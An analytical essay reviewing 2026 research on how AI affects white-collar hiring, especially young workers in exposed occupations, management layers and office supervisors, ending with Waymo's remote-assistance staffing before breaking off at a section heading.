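White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). Their figures come from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups that calculate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers attribute this shortfall to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs. A shortfall is what we would expect if AI were already displacing office workers because their work is cheap to automate, but the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

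Economists cannot separate these causes using national job totals, so they compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it cannot, or firms that use AI with firms that do not.

Clerical jobs were disappearing long before generative AI. In Autor and Thompson's data, the number of US accounting clerks fell by almost a third between 1980 and 2018, or about 1 percent a year. At that pace, another 3.5 percent of the jobs would have disappeared between late 2022 and mid-2026 even without chatbots, so only a clearly faster decline would be evidence of an effect from AI. In software, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts computer programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, separately from software developers, who also design software. The number of programmers was already falling, and the number of developers rising, well before 2022.

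### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of US firms that use the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, divide them into fifths, and count the workers of each age in each fifth.

Their August 2026 revision finds no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace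 with the rest (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start), up from 15 percent in July 2025. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations rose by about 10 percent.

The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Suppose a company employs 100 junior clerks and 30 percent of them leave each year. If it hires 24 a year instead of 30, it will have about 87 clerks after three years without dismissing anyone.

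Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do, which separate tasks that users hand over from tasks they work on with the model. Young people's employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's tendency to hand tasks over. The effect shrank with each older age group. Where people mostly used AI as a helper, young workers saw no such decline, and employment rose slightly among workers in their forties.

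Software developers and customer service representatives are the best-known cases. In both occupations, employment fell among young people but held steady or grew among older workers, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, their estimate for the youngest workers barely changed, so the result does not depend on software.

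Two other checks by Brynjolfsson and colleagues matter more for clerical work. Young people also fell behind in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, including bookkeeping clerks, file clerks and receptionists, so remote work cannot be the whole explanation. And in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the gap extends to workers up to age 30. They infer that experience may protect people in these occupations less than it protects graduates. Most clerical jobs do not require a degree, so this finding is a worse sign for office clerks than the overall result.

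### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and give several reasons for doubt. The most important is education. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percent relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference shrinks to 9 percent when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if graduates' jobs did badly because the pandemic left graduates less well prepared. But if those jobs did badly because AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

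By mid-2020, a few months into the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Some of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, but relative employment was back at its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years afterwards.

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so they are an obvious alternative explanation. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation usually responds to interest rates does not change the 18 percent figure. But the adjustment relies on rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected industries producing goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software companies. The timing is stronger evidence against this explanation, because the gap kept widening after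 rates peaked and began to fall.

The gap is also much smaller in a large government survey, the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows young workers in the most exposed jobs only 2 percent behind those in the least exposed, too little to distinguish from no gap. The ADP records show a 13 percent gap for the same period. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. ADP's clients in the sample also tend to be larger than the average US firm.

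Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the gap in other public data. In employers' quarterly records from 21 states, young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent relative to other industries by the end of 2025, after subtracting the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. In a monthly household survey, the estimated decline was about 12 percent, but it dropped to 2 percent when they weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally.

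They then ran the employer comparison on two earlier downturns. The gap was about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession, so a gap of this size can arise without AI. This time, however, the economy was not in recession, and the number of older workers in exposed industries seems to have held steady, whereas it fell in the earlier episodes. Both differences fit the idea that something has changed specifically for juniors, but Meng and Chen point out that their data cannot show what it was.

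### Written knowledge and long experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge. To examine this, they scored each occupation on both. The codified score is based mainly on the formal education a job requires, along with subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score is based mainly on required work experience and on-the-job training, along with activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Employment grew more slowly for young people in occupations with high codified scores, and faster for mid-career and senior workers in occupations with high tacit scores. When the researchers adjusted for education, only the result for tacit knowledge held.

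The scores are less useful for skilled routine work, because requiring years of experience raises a job's tacit score even when the work follows written rules. An experienced bookkeeper may look safe because she has know-how that no manual contains, which protects her until AI acquires it. Or she may look safe only because she already has the job and her employer finds it easier not to replace a clerk who left, in which case her protection lasts until she leaves or the firm makes cuts.

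One way to tell them apart is to look at experienced people who change employers, since they have skill but no existing position to protect them. Starting pay for older new hires rose slightly faster in exposed jobs than in others, which suggests that firms are still willing to pay for experience. This is only weak evidence, because pay can also rise if firms become choosier about whom they hire.

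Pay otherwise changed little. Base salaries show no clear difference by age or exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which are an important part of pay in software. So far, young workers in exposed occupations have had fewer jobs at about the same pay, which does not match the expertise model's forecast of lower pay and possibly more jobs for junior engineers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that opposing effects on pay may be cancelling out, or that employers are slow to change salaries.

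### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores cannot show whether a particular employer uses AI, but three recent studies identify employers that do. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, linked an official survey of firms to monthly wage records. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched 21,559 US customers of Ramp, a business payments company, to workforce records from the data firm Revelio Labs.

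| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Bonin and colleagues | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an adopter | Firms that advertised a job installing or running generative AI | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 | Firms that spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row |
| Compared with | Firms that placed no such advertisement | Firms reporting no AI use, each measured against its own earlier trend | Firms that adopted later |
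| Junior or young staff | Down about 9 percent after six quarters | Sharpest fall among young graduates | Up 12 percent at heavy spenders |
| Other results | No break in the trend for senior staff | Total employment 11 percent lower by late 2025 | Total employment up 10 percent at heavy spenders, unchanged at light ones |

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI mainly cut junior hiring, and that tasks AI could do became rarer in their advertisements for junior jobs but not for senior ones. But junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared and well before AI could do much of a junior's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have stopped hiring for roles they expected to automate soon. The jobs could come back if those firms expected too much of AI, but firms that were merely early have less reason to change course now that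 models are far more capable.

The method misses firms whose staff use AI but that never advertised a job for it. This probably makes the measured effect too small, because some firms that use AI are counted in the comparison group. Adopters are also much larger than other firms on average, making up 3.7 percent of firms but about 16 percent of jobs.

The Danish result comes entirely from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose total employment ended 2025 about 15 percent below its earlier trend. Larger adopters kept their total staff on trend but moved jobs away from exposed occupations. Across all adopters, employment fell about 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent in others, again through less hiring, while wages did not respond. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this, since a firm might adopt AI and limit hiring as parts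 of one plan. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable for them, which also makes successful automation less likely to explain the whole fall. The trend may be unreliable because it rests on only two years, 2021 and 2022, when many firms were rebuilding after the pandemic.

Kharazian and colleagues, by contrast, report that firms in the top third for AI spending per employee had about 10 percent more staff, averaged over the two years after they adopted AI, than similar firms that adopted it later. Administrative and engineering jobs both rose by 7 to 8 percent. But these firms are unusual. They averaged 27 employees, so a 10 percent gain is about three people. The typical one was also already growing by 8.9 percent a year before it adopted AI, compared with 1.6 percent for firms that never did. Their early AI spending was about $34 per employee a month, or roughly $900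 a month for an average firm.

Such a small purchase seems unlikely to pay for three more employees. At least part of the growth more likely came from something else that led firms to buy AI and hire people at the same time, such as new investment. Among Ramp's adopters, 34 percent had venture capital backing, compared with 10 percent of non-adopters. Comparing early adopters with later ones controls for lasting differences between the two groups, but not for a funding round just before a firm's first AI subscription. In 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months that Kharazian and colleagues checked, the heavy spenders' employment already differed measurably from that of the comparison firms.

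### Why the findings differ

Ramp's heavy spenders and the shrinking Danish adopters are both small firms, so size alone cannot explain why these studies differ. The kind of small firm may matter more. When Bonin and colleagues ranked small firms by how fast they grew relative to their trend, the fastest-growing adopters did about as well as the fastest-growing non-adopters. The gap between adopters and non-adopters was among firms in the middle of the ranking and below. Ramp's heavy spenders are mostly young technology and professional companies with plenty of new work to do, and they look more like the firms at the top of the Danish ranking. An established manufacturer's accounts office, which has a limited number of invoices to process, looks more like the firms in the middle.

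Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also mislead about total employment. Suppose two companies each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 employees, while its rival shrinks to 85. The adopter gained jobs relative to its rival, but total employment fell from 200 to 195. Comparing occupations captures the jobs lost at both companies, but it also picks up anything else that reduces employment in occupations exposed to AI.

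Danish data provide a rare measure of that second problem. Exposed industries in Denmark lost jobs relative to others, but only about a quarter of the difference came from AI adoption. The rest arose because exposed industries contained more firms that were shrinking anyway. If the same were true in the United States, most of the gap in the payroll records would have causes other than a firm's own use of AI. The same may not be true, because the Danish calculation covers workers of all ages, while the American gap is confined to the young. The Danish calculation also doesn't count firms that lose business to AI without using it.

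### Graduates, surveys and the whole economy

The number of young people in exposed jobs can fall without youth unemployment rising. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used monthly US household data to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when the newest graduates were looking for work. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

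Both findings can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, and one who went back to university is not in the sample. Fairlie and Wu's evidence therefore weighs against mass unemployment among graduates, but not against a shortage of junior office jobs. They found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work remotely, which supports one of the rival explanations.

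Firms mostly report that AI has not changed their employment. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, cites a Census Bureau survey that asked businesses whether AI had changed their total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent said it had raised employment, 2.0 percent said it had lowered it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Only about 18 percent of firms were using AI. If only those firms could report an effect, about one in nine of them had reduced its staff because of AI, and slightly more had increased it. The question is also better at detecting layoffs than slower hiring, because a manager who recruited three graduates instead of four may not think of that as a change AI made to the firm's employment.

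Federal Reserve economists came to a similar view of the wider economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the effects on the labour market so far are small and mixed, with some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us". They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not reflect the more capable models released that autumn.

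### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The figures for announced layoffs are more dramatic. Employers blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts in the first seven months of 2026, about 24 percent of all the cuts they announced and more than twice as many as they blamed on AI in all of 2025. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports the count, which comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

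The count is weak evidence about automation, because it records the reason an employer gives and nobody checks whether software now does the work. A company that hired too many people in 2021 or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, and a company that sells AI has a further reason to say so. Some firms may also be cutting staff to pay for AI, or because they expect it to do the work later. Those cuts are a consequence of AI, but they do not show that AI can do the jobs. Total announced cuts fell by 41 percent from the same months of 2025, even as AI became a more common explanation for them.

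The count can also be too low. The payroll, LinkedIn and Danish studies all find that employment fell through reduced hiring, and firms do not announce the vacancies they leave unfilled. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, sensibly advises readers to be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI, but a study of growing young companies cannot support a claim as broad as the title.

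### What later figures could settle

The evidence so far justifies neither alarm nor much comfort about skilled routine work. At ADP's clients, experienced workers in exposed occupations are not losing jobs, as they should be, along with less experienced workers, if being cheap to automate were enough to eliminate a job. This favours the view that automating part of a job makes the rest more valuable, at least for people who already have experience. But firms that expect to need fewer people usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so the same figures could reflect an early stage of the displacement that the first and fourth views predict. Broad occupation counts also don't show whether workers are moving into checking, since a bookkeeper who stops preparing reconciliations and starts reviewing them is still counted as a bookkeeper. Managers and office supervisors need separate evidence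 because an employer can cut a layer of management without touching the jobs below it.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now updates the ADP figures by age and exposure, so it can show whether the gap moves up the age range. Employment alone would be misleading, because people whom firms did not hire at 24 will be missing from the workforce at 30 even if AI never learns to do a 30-year-old's work. New hires are a better test. If firms also stop recruiting experienced people into exposed jobs, or start dismissing those they have, better models are probably taking over experienced workers' tasks as well. If firms keep recruiting experienced people at rising pay while junior hiring stays low, experience is still scarce, and it is unclear where firms will get it once they have stopped training beginners.

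Official job counts can help show how AI is affecting particular occupations. If bookkeeping jobs fall much faster than the old rate of 1 percent a year, that would suggest AI is eliminating them faster than earlier software did. If programmer jobs keep declining while developer jobs increase, AI is probably taking over the coding and leaving the design to people. A fall in both would weaken the argument that cheaper software creates enough new demand to keep engineers employed.

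To establish the cause, researchers need to know which firms used AI before they changed their hiring. Meng and Chen ask for employers' records of recruitment, replacement and departures, linked to that earlier use of AI. Lower interest rates would provide another test. If firms start hiring again when rates fall, and young people return to jobs exposed to AI as fast as to others, then AI was not the main reason they were missing from those jobs.

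## Are managers and office supervisors being cut?

*The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) found that Canadian companies that bought robots employed more workers but fewer managers. The robots welded, packed and moved goods, so automation can reduce the need for supervisors even when the machines cannot supervise anyone.

*The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020), a version of the research for Statistics Canada, uses import records to identify robot purchases and a government workplace survey to count managers. When a firm's stock of robots doubled, it had about 5 percent fewer managers and slightly more other employees. In a cruder comparison, the number of managers fell by half between 2001 and 2004 at firms with robots and by 4 percent at firms without them. Firms with robots hired fewer new managers, and more of their existing managers left.

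Dixon's main explanation is that robots make production more consistent. A tired welder makes mistakes, and a worker with a quota may find ways to game it, so a manager has to monitor both. Robots need less monitoring. Firms with more robots were also more likely to report that a reorganisation had made performance easier to measure. Another possible reason is that the workforce shifted from middle-skilled workers to low-skilled and high-skilled ones, who may need a different kind of management.

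The managers who stayed lost some authority. Workers took over decisions about training, and owners or head office took over the choice of production technology. This fits poorly with the view that automation leaves people with the more valuable part of their job.

The firms that bought robots gave more weight to improving quality, but no more weight to cutting labour costs, so they were less likely to have been already planning to remove managers. However, the strongest test of cause and effect covers only total employment. The evidence on managers comes from comparing similar firms, so a new owner or a change of strategy could have both brought in robots and removed managers. Nearly all of the halving happened within two years, which is fast for a change caused by better quality control.

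AI agents may not have the same effect. A robot repeats the same weld, while an agent can process a hundred invoices correctly and then invent an order number for the next one. A supervisor might have to watch an agent more closely than they would watch a clerk, at least until its errors are rare.

### AI investment before ChatGPT

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, studied an earlier generation of AI, used mainly for prediction. They followed listed US companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018 and measured each firm's investment in AI by the share of its staff with AI skills, using a large database of résumés. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with a 1.6 percent rise in the share of junior employees and falls of 0.8 percent in the share of middle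 managers and 0.7 percent in the share of senior staff. These changes add up to almost zero, so they are probably percentage points of the whole workforce.

They suggest a "knowledge hierarchy" mechanism, in which workers who can solve more problems themselves need fewer managers. But the résumés don't show who asked whom for help. Firms that invested in AI also hired more graduates and technical specialists, who may need less supervision with or without AI. However, Babina and colleagues found that a firm's hierarchy in 2010 did not predict how much it later invested in AI, so companies with many managers were not simply buying AI to reduce their number.

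The share of managers can fall without their number falling. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of them middle managers, and the middle managers' share drops from 20 to 19.2 percent. The company has eight fewer middle managers if it stays the same size, but about two more if it grows by 5 percent. The same researchers had found earlier that firms investing in AI grew, so many middle managers at these firms may have kept their jobs while the firms hired more junior staff.

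### Less project management with Copilot

The best-known study of generative AI and management work looks at people who run open-source software projects. These maintainers write code, but those with successful projects also receive many bug reports, requests and proposed changes from strangers. In June 2022 GitHub began giving some maintainers free access to Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code. GitHub ranked projects by an undisclosed formula, and only maintainers of projects on one side of a cut-off qualified.

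Maintainers just above and just below the cut-off for free Copilot access should be much alike, apart from that access. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, compared them to estimate Copilot's effect over two years, with data on 50,032 developers. Qualifying for free access raised coding from about 44 to 49 percent of a developer's recorded activity and lowered project management from about 40 to 30 percent. The effects peaked in the first year and then shrank, but did not disappear.

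Developers with access to Copilot worked more on their own. They uploaded more code directly and asked fewer people to review it. They also closed issues at a higher rate, which suggests they were not just neglecting the management work. Less skilled developers changed their habits the most. Hoffmann and colleagues think people asked Copilot about problems they would otherwise have raised with other developers.

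The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. Qualifying raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about 6 percentage points, from 10 to 16 percent. Even if all those extra users had stopped doing project management entirely, the average would have fallen by about 2.5 points, not 10. Copilot could have helped people who never used it, since a maintainer who clears a backlog saves time for everyone else on the project. The cut-off may also reflect some other difference between projects.

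"Project management" here means sorting fault reports, assigning them, keeping planning boards and reviewing proposed changes. It does not include hiring people or telling someone their work is not good enough. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* (2025) reports that Hoffmann's team expects companies to need fewer middle managers as a result. This is an inference, because the team measured how developers spent their time, not how many managers companies employed.

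### What the official counts show

The two official US surveys disagree about whether office supervisors are becoming scarcer.

| Office supervisors in the US | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of employers | 1,504,570 | 1,495,580 | 1,436,680 |
| Survey of households, full-time employees only | 1,038,000 | 1,072,000 | 1,181,000 |

Employers reported a fall of 3.9 percent in the latest year, while households reported a rise of 10 percent. The employer figure for 2023 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, and the 2024 figure comes from a page of the bureau's data, *First-Line Supervisors of Office and Administrative Support Workers salary*. The household figures come from FRED's *Employed full time* (2026).

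Neither change is reliable. The employer survey combines six rounds of responses collected over three years, so the estimates for 2024 and 2025 share four of their six rounds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics designed it to give detail by place and occupation, and it measures year-to-year change poorly. The household survey reaches far fewer supervisors and depends on how people describe their own jobs. A clerk whose title changes to "office lead" but whose duties stay the same could be counted as a new supervisor.

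Pay shows no sign of a collapse in demand either. According to Wagedex's *First-Line Supervisors of Office and Administrative Support Workers Salary* (2026), the supervisors' median pay rose 3.6 percent after inflation from 2023 to 2025. But it had fallen 7 percent in the previous two years, when prices rose quickly, so this may be only a partial recovery.

The employer survey counted 11.1 million people in management occupations in May 2025. The household survey, which also includes people who run their own businesses, shows a small drop from 20.9 million in 2023 to 20.7 million in 2024. Both totals include chief executives and restaurant managers, so a large change among middle managers might not show up in them.

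The bureau expects the number of office supervisors to stay almost the same until 2035, with a gain of about 900 jobs. Over the same period, it expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, partly because of automation and AI, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). Together, these changes would shrink the average team from about eleven workers to ten and a half. This is the opposite of flattening, in which each supervisor manages more people, though a forecast of this kind could easily miss a sudden change in how firms organise offices.

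### Job postings and surveys

Private data look worse for managers. US job postings for middle managers were about 42 percent lower in late 2025 than at their April 2022 peak, according to Revelio Labs figures reported by Quartz. AEEN's *The trend towards delayering to gain agility has left middle management*, a press release, cites a different data firm's finding that managerial positions fell by 6.1 percent between May 2022 and May 2025. Middle managers made up 32 percent of layoffs in 2023, up from 20 percent in 2019.

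AI does not explain the timing well. Postings peaked seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and just after interest rates began to rise. In 2023, when middle managers' share of layoffs was already high, hardly any company had AI that could coordinate a team. In an earlier Revelio comparison, described by The Wealth Advisor, postings had fallen 43 percent for middle managers and 57 percent for senior leaders. If the main cause were software that passes information between layers of management, postings for middle managers should have fallen most.

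*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no drop in job postings in the industries and firms that use more AI. It covered only total postings, so it would not show whether a company advertised for fewer managers and more engineers. Revelio Labs (2026) found a small change in what employers ask for. The share of middle-management postings asking for leadership skills rose by 3.2 percentage points in a year, more than for junior or senior posts.

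*AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of the 15,000 professionals in a worldwide Korn Ferry survey said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year. This suggests that the practice is common, but many employees of the same large company could have reported the same cut. The figure also doesn't distinguish between losing one regional director and removing several layers. Goldman calls the flattening "far from mainstream" and says the biggest changes are at companies with advanced technology.

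Engineering managers who still have their jobs often have more to do. In a survey of 600 engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 29 percent had more people reporting to them than a year earlier and 22 percent had more teams. Sixty-three percent said the scope of their job had grown. O'Reilly, which reports these figures, argues that a role with growing scope is not contracting. That is true of the role, but the survey left out managers who had already lost their jobs, and some of the extra teams were presumably theirs.

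### Fewer managers or larger teams

Wider spans of control, meaning more workers per manager, are often confused with lost management jobs. A company with 1,000 workers and 100 managers has a span of 10, which it can widen by cutting managers or by hiring more workers and keeping every manager.

| What the company does | Workers | Managers | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
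| Grows without adding managers | 1,200 | 100 | 12 |
| Removes managers only | 1,000 | 83 | 12 |
| Automates clerical work and cuts both | 700 | 85 | 8.2 |

The second and third rows have the same average span, although nobody loses a job in the second and 17 managers lose theirs in the third. In the last row, 15 managers lose their jobs and the span still narrows, as can happen early on in Xu and colleagues' model.

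Dixon's robot study includes both measures. Span of control rose only slightly with robot investment. Doubling the robot stock added about a quarter of a person to each manager's team, counting indirect reports.

Management jobs could also disappear if startups with fewer layers of management take business from older companies, even if no firm announces that it has removed a layer. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kim and Koning showing that startups built around AI are smaller and flatter than comparable firms. These startups also employ more engineers, who may need fewer managers anyway. In their own data from companies using ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career staff sent many more messages than senior staff. Some of those messages may replace questions to a supervisor, but nobody has measured how many.

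### What companies say about their cuts

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20 percent of its workforce in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "the vast majority of those we laid off last week were measurers", by which he meant middle managers and people in finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition. He said the company was keeping its "builders", such as engineers, and its "sellers", and had a record number of open positions in areas that drive growth.

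An accounts supervisor is a measurer under this definition, as are most of the people who would check AI's output. The Cloudflare cuts therefore count against the view that human work will move towards verification, and against the common belief that programmers will lose their jobs first. But Prince's account is not evidence that software now does the measurers' work, since a company that removes its internal auditors may not find out for years what they used to catch.

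Cloudflare's record revenue rules out a shortage of customers as the reason for the cuts, but the company may still have been under pressure to spend less on administration and more on growth. Companies faced that pressure long before AI.

Amazon gave a different reason. It announced plans to raise the number of workers per supervisor by 15 percent, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, presented this as a fight against bureaucracy. With the same workforce, Amazon would need about 13 percent fewer supervisors. It could also reach the target by hiring more workers or by turning some managers back into ordinary team members. By December 2025, Fortune was listing Amazon among the companies that were removing management layers and using AI agents for routine work, but this does not show that the agents were the reason for Amazon's plan.

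Block, a payments company, made a much larger cut of 40 percent of its workforce, which Tunguz (2026) mentions when discussing how AI changes hiring. A cut of that size affects far more than management, so it is little help in judging whether AI replaces managers in particular.

At least part of the flattening probably corrects earlier over-hiring. O'Reilly describes how management layers at technology companies "ballooned" in 2021 and 2022, before the cuts began. Suppose a company grew from 100 to 140 managers in that period and now has 110. Its layoffs look dramatic, but it still has ten more managers than before the boom. Some companies may also be following a fashion. Meta, Google and Amazon made "flattening" respectable to announce, and a chief executive who copies them can now give AI as the reason. Companies that are not mainly software businesses have also cut management. Citigroup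 went from 13 layers to eight, and UPS removed 12,000 managerial posts.

Cutting a layer of management also removes fewer jobs than it sounds. If every manager oversees ten people, a company with 1,000 workers has 100 first-line supervisors, 10 middle managers and one head. Removing the middle layer eliminates 9 percent of the management posts and none of the supervisors. The accounts supervisor would keep her job, but her boss would have much less time for her.

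### Passing on information and looking after people

Companies expect AI to take over mostly the parts of managers' work that involve passing information along. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync, and that software can now do this coordination. At a Fortune conference, a Zillow executive said that managers freed from such details could oversee larger teams, and a Workday executive expected managers to become coaches. All three have something to sell or a project to defend, but Williamson's estimate can help work out how much larger teams could get.

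Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week and has ten people, so each takes four hours of her time. Suppose also that coordinating takes a third of her week, or about 13 hours. If AI saves ten of those hours, each person takes three hours and she can manage 13 people. If AI removes all of the coordinating, she can manage 15. To manage more, she must spend less time on each person's problems. O'Reilly mentions experiments in which 50 people report to one supervisor, which would leave 48 minutes a week for each person, and less after the supervisor's own work. The hours that still need a person are the floor in Farach's agent-capital model.

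Software can easily take over an office supervisor's scheduling and record-checking, but not her difficult conversations with clerks. AI could draft what she says to them, though this may backfire. Kate Niederhoffer of BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, reports that the more employees believe AI was involved in a manager's praise or criticism, the less they think of that manager.

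That reaction protects coaching only while there are people to coach. A supervisor who goes from managing eleven clerks to managing three clerks and a set of agents has fewer careers to discuss and fewer quarrels to settle. Even though coaching is hard to automate, a company may not need a full-time supervisor for what remains of it. A software manager whose team is growing has more people to coach, which may be why so many engineering leaders report wider responsibilities.

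Companies can also assign more employees to each manager by cutting back on coaching. Employees then get less help, but in the company's accounts the saving would look the same as one from AI.

### How to isolate AI's part

The most convincing study would be an experiment inside a large company with, say, 200 similar offices. The company would give coordinating agents to half of them, chosen at random, a year or two before the rest. If the first group goes from 100 managers to 85 and the second from 100 to 92, the agents account for seven of the first group's 15 lost jobs. The other eight would have been cut anyway, because of budgets, over-hiring or a preference for flat structures at head office. Each office would have to set its own number of managers, since a company-wide target would produce the same cuts with or without the agents.

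Few companies would agree to this, so researchers will probably have to work with existing records. They could count managers before and after AI adoption in the data that Kharazian and colleagues used, but the heaviest AI users in that data are too small to have much middle management. Researchers would need data from companies with several layers of management, including records of who reports to whom, because job titles are unreliable. A "product manager", for example, may have no staff.

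Such records would let researchers test the rival explanations. If firms are correcting over-hiring, the deepest cuts should come where management grew most in 2021 and 2022, whether or not the firm uses AI. If firms are following a fashion, cuts should follow announcements by competitors. If AI is the cause, cuts should come only after a firm adopts the tools, and mainly in departments where managers spent their time passing on information. Researchers would also have to track staff turnover, errors and complaints for a few years to find out whether the agents had taken over the managers' work or the company had just stopped doing it.

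## How many people working systems need as they improve

The number of human hours a partly automated service needs is its output multiplied by the human time each unit takes. According to the fourth view, human time per unit will fall quickly as AI improves, so supervisory jobs can last only if output grows as fast.

Waymo's driverless taxis allow a partial check of both numbers. The company has disclosed how many remote staff help its cars, and California requires it to report rides, miles and stops. The remote staff wait for an exception, settle it without driving the car, and move on to the next car. The accounts supervisor works in much the same way when an agent sends her an invoice with no matching order.

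### Vehicles per person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Each week, the fleet was driving over 4 million miles and providing over 400,000 rides.

The figure of 43 cars per assistant includes cars that are parked or charging. If moving cars average 15 miles an hour, about 1,590 are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant.

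Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock also takes far more than 70 employees. Waymo describes nine-hour shifts in a letter published by Senator Markey's office, which investigated the industry in early 2026. Three of these shifts cover a day, so if each person works five shifts a week, filling 70 positions takes 294 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

| Measure, February 2026 | Estimate |
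|---|---|
| Vehicles per assistant on duty | 43 |
| Moving vehicles per assistant on duty | 23 |
| Vehicles per assistant employed | 10 |
| Assistants' paid time per ride | 1.8 minutes |

The first two rows measure the span of control, and the third is a better guide to jobs. The last row can be compared with ordinary taxis. If a human driver completes two rides an hour, 400,000 rides take 200,000 hours of driving, the work of 5,000 full-time drivers. The assistants work about 11,800 hours, one seventeenth as much.

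Remote assistance is only part of the human work. Waymo also relies on mechanics, cleaners, electricians, security guards, depot managers and drivers who test the technology, and says it is creating "thousands of jobs" in the United States. If, for illustration, 3,000 people did this work full time, they would add 18 minutes to the human time for each ride. The total would then be about 20 minutes a ride, which is a third less than the driver's 30 minutes rather than 94 percent less. Some of these jobs end when a depot is finished, and taxis with drivers need mechanics too. But a count of the people who handle exceptions can still miss most of the people a system needs.

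### What the remote assistants do

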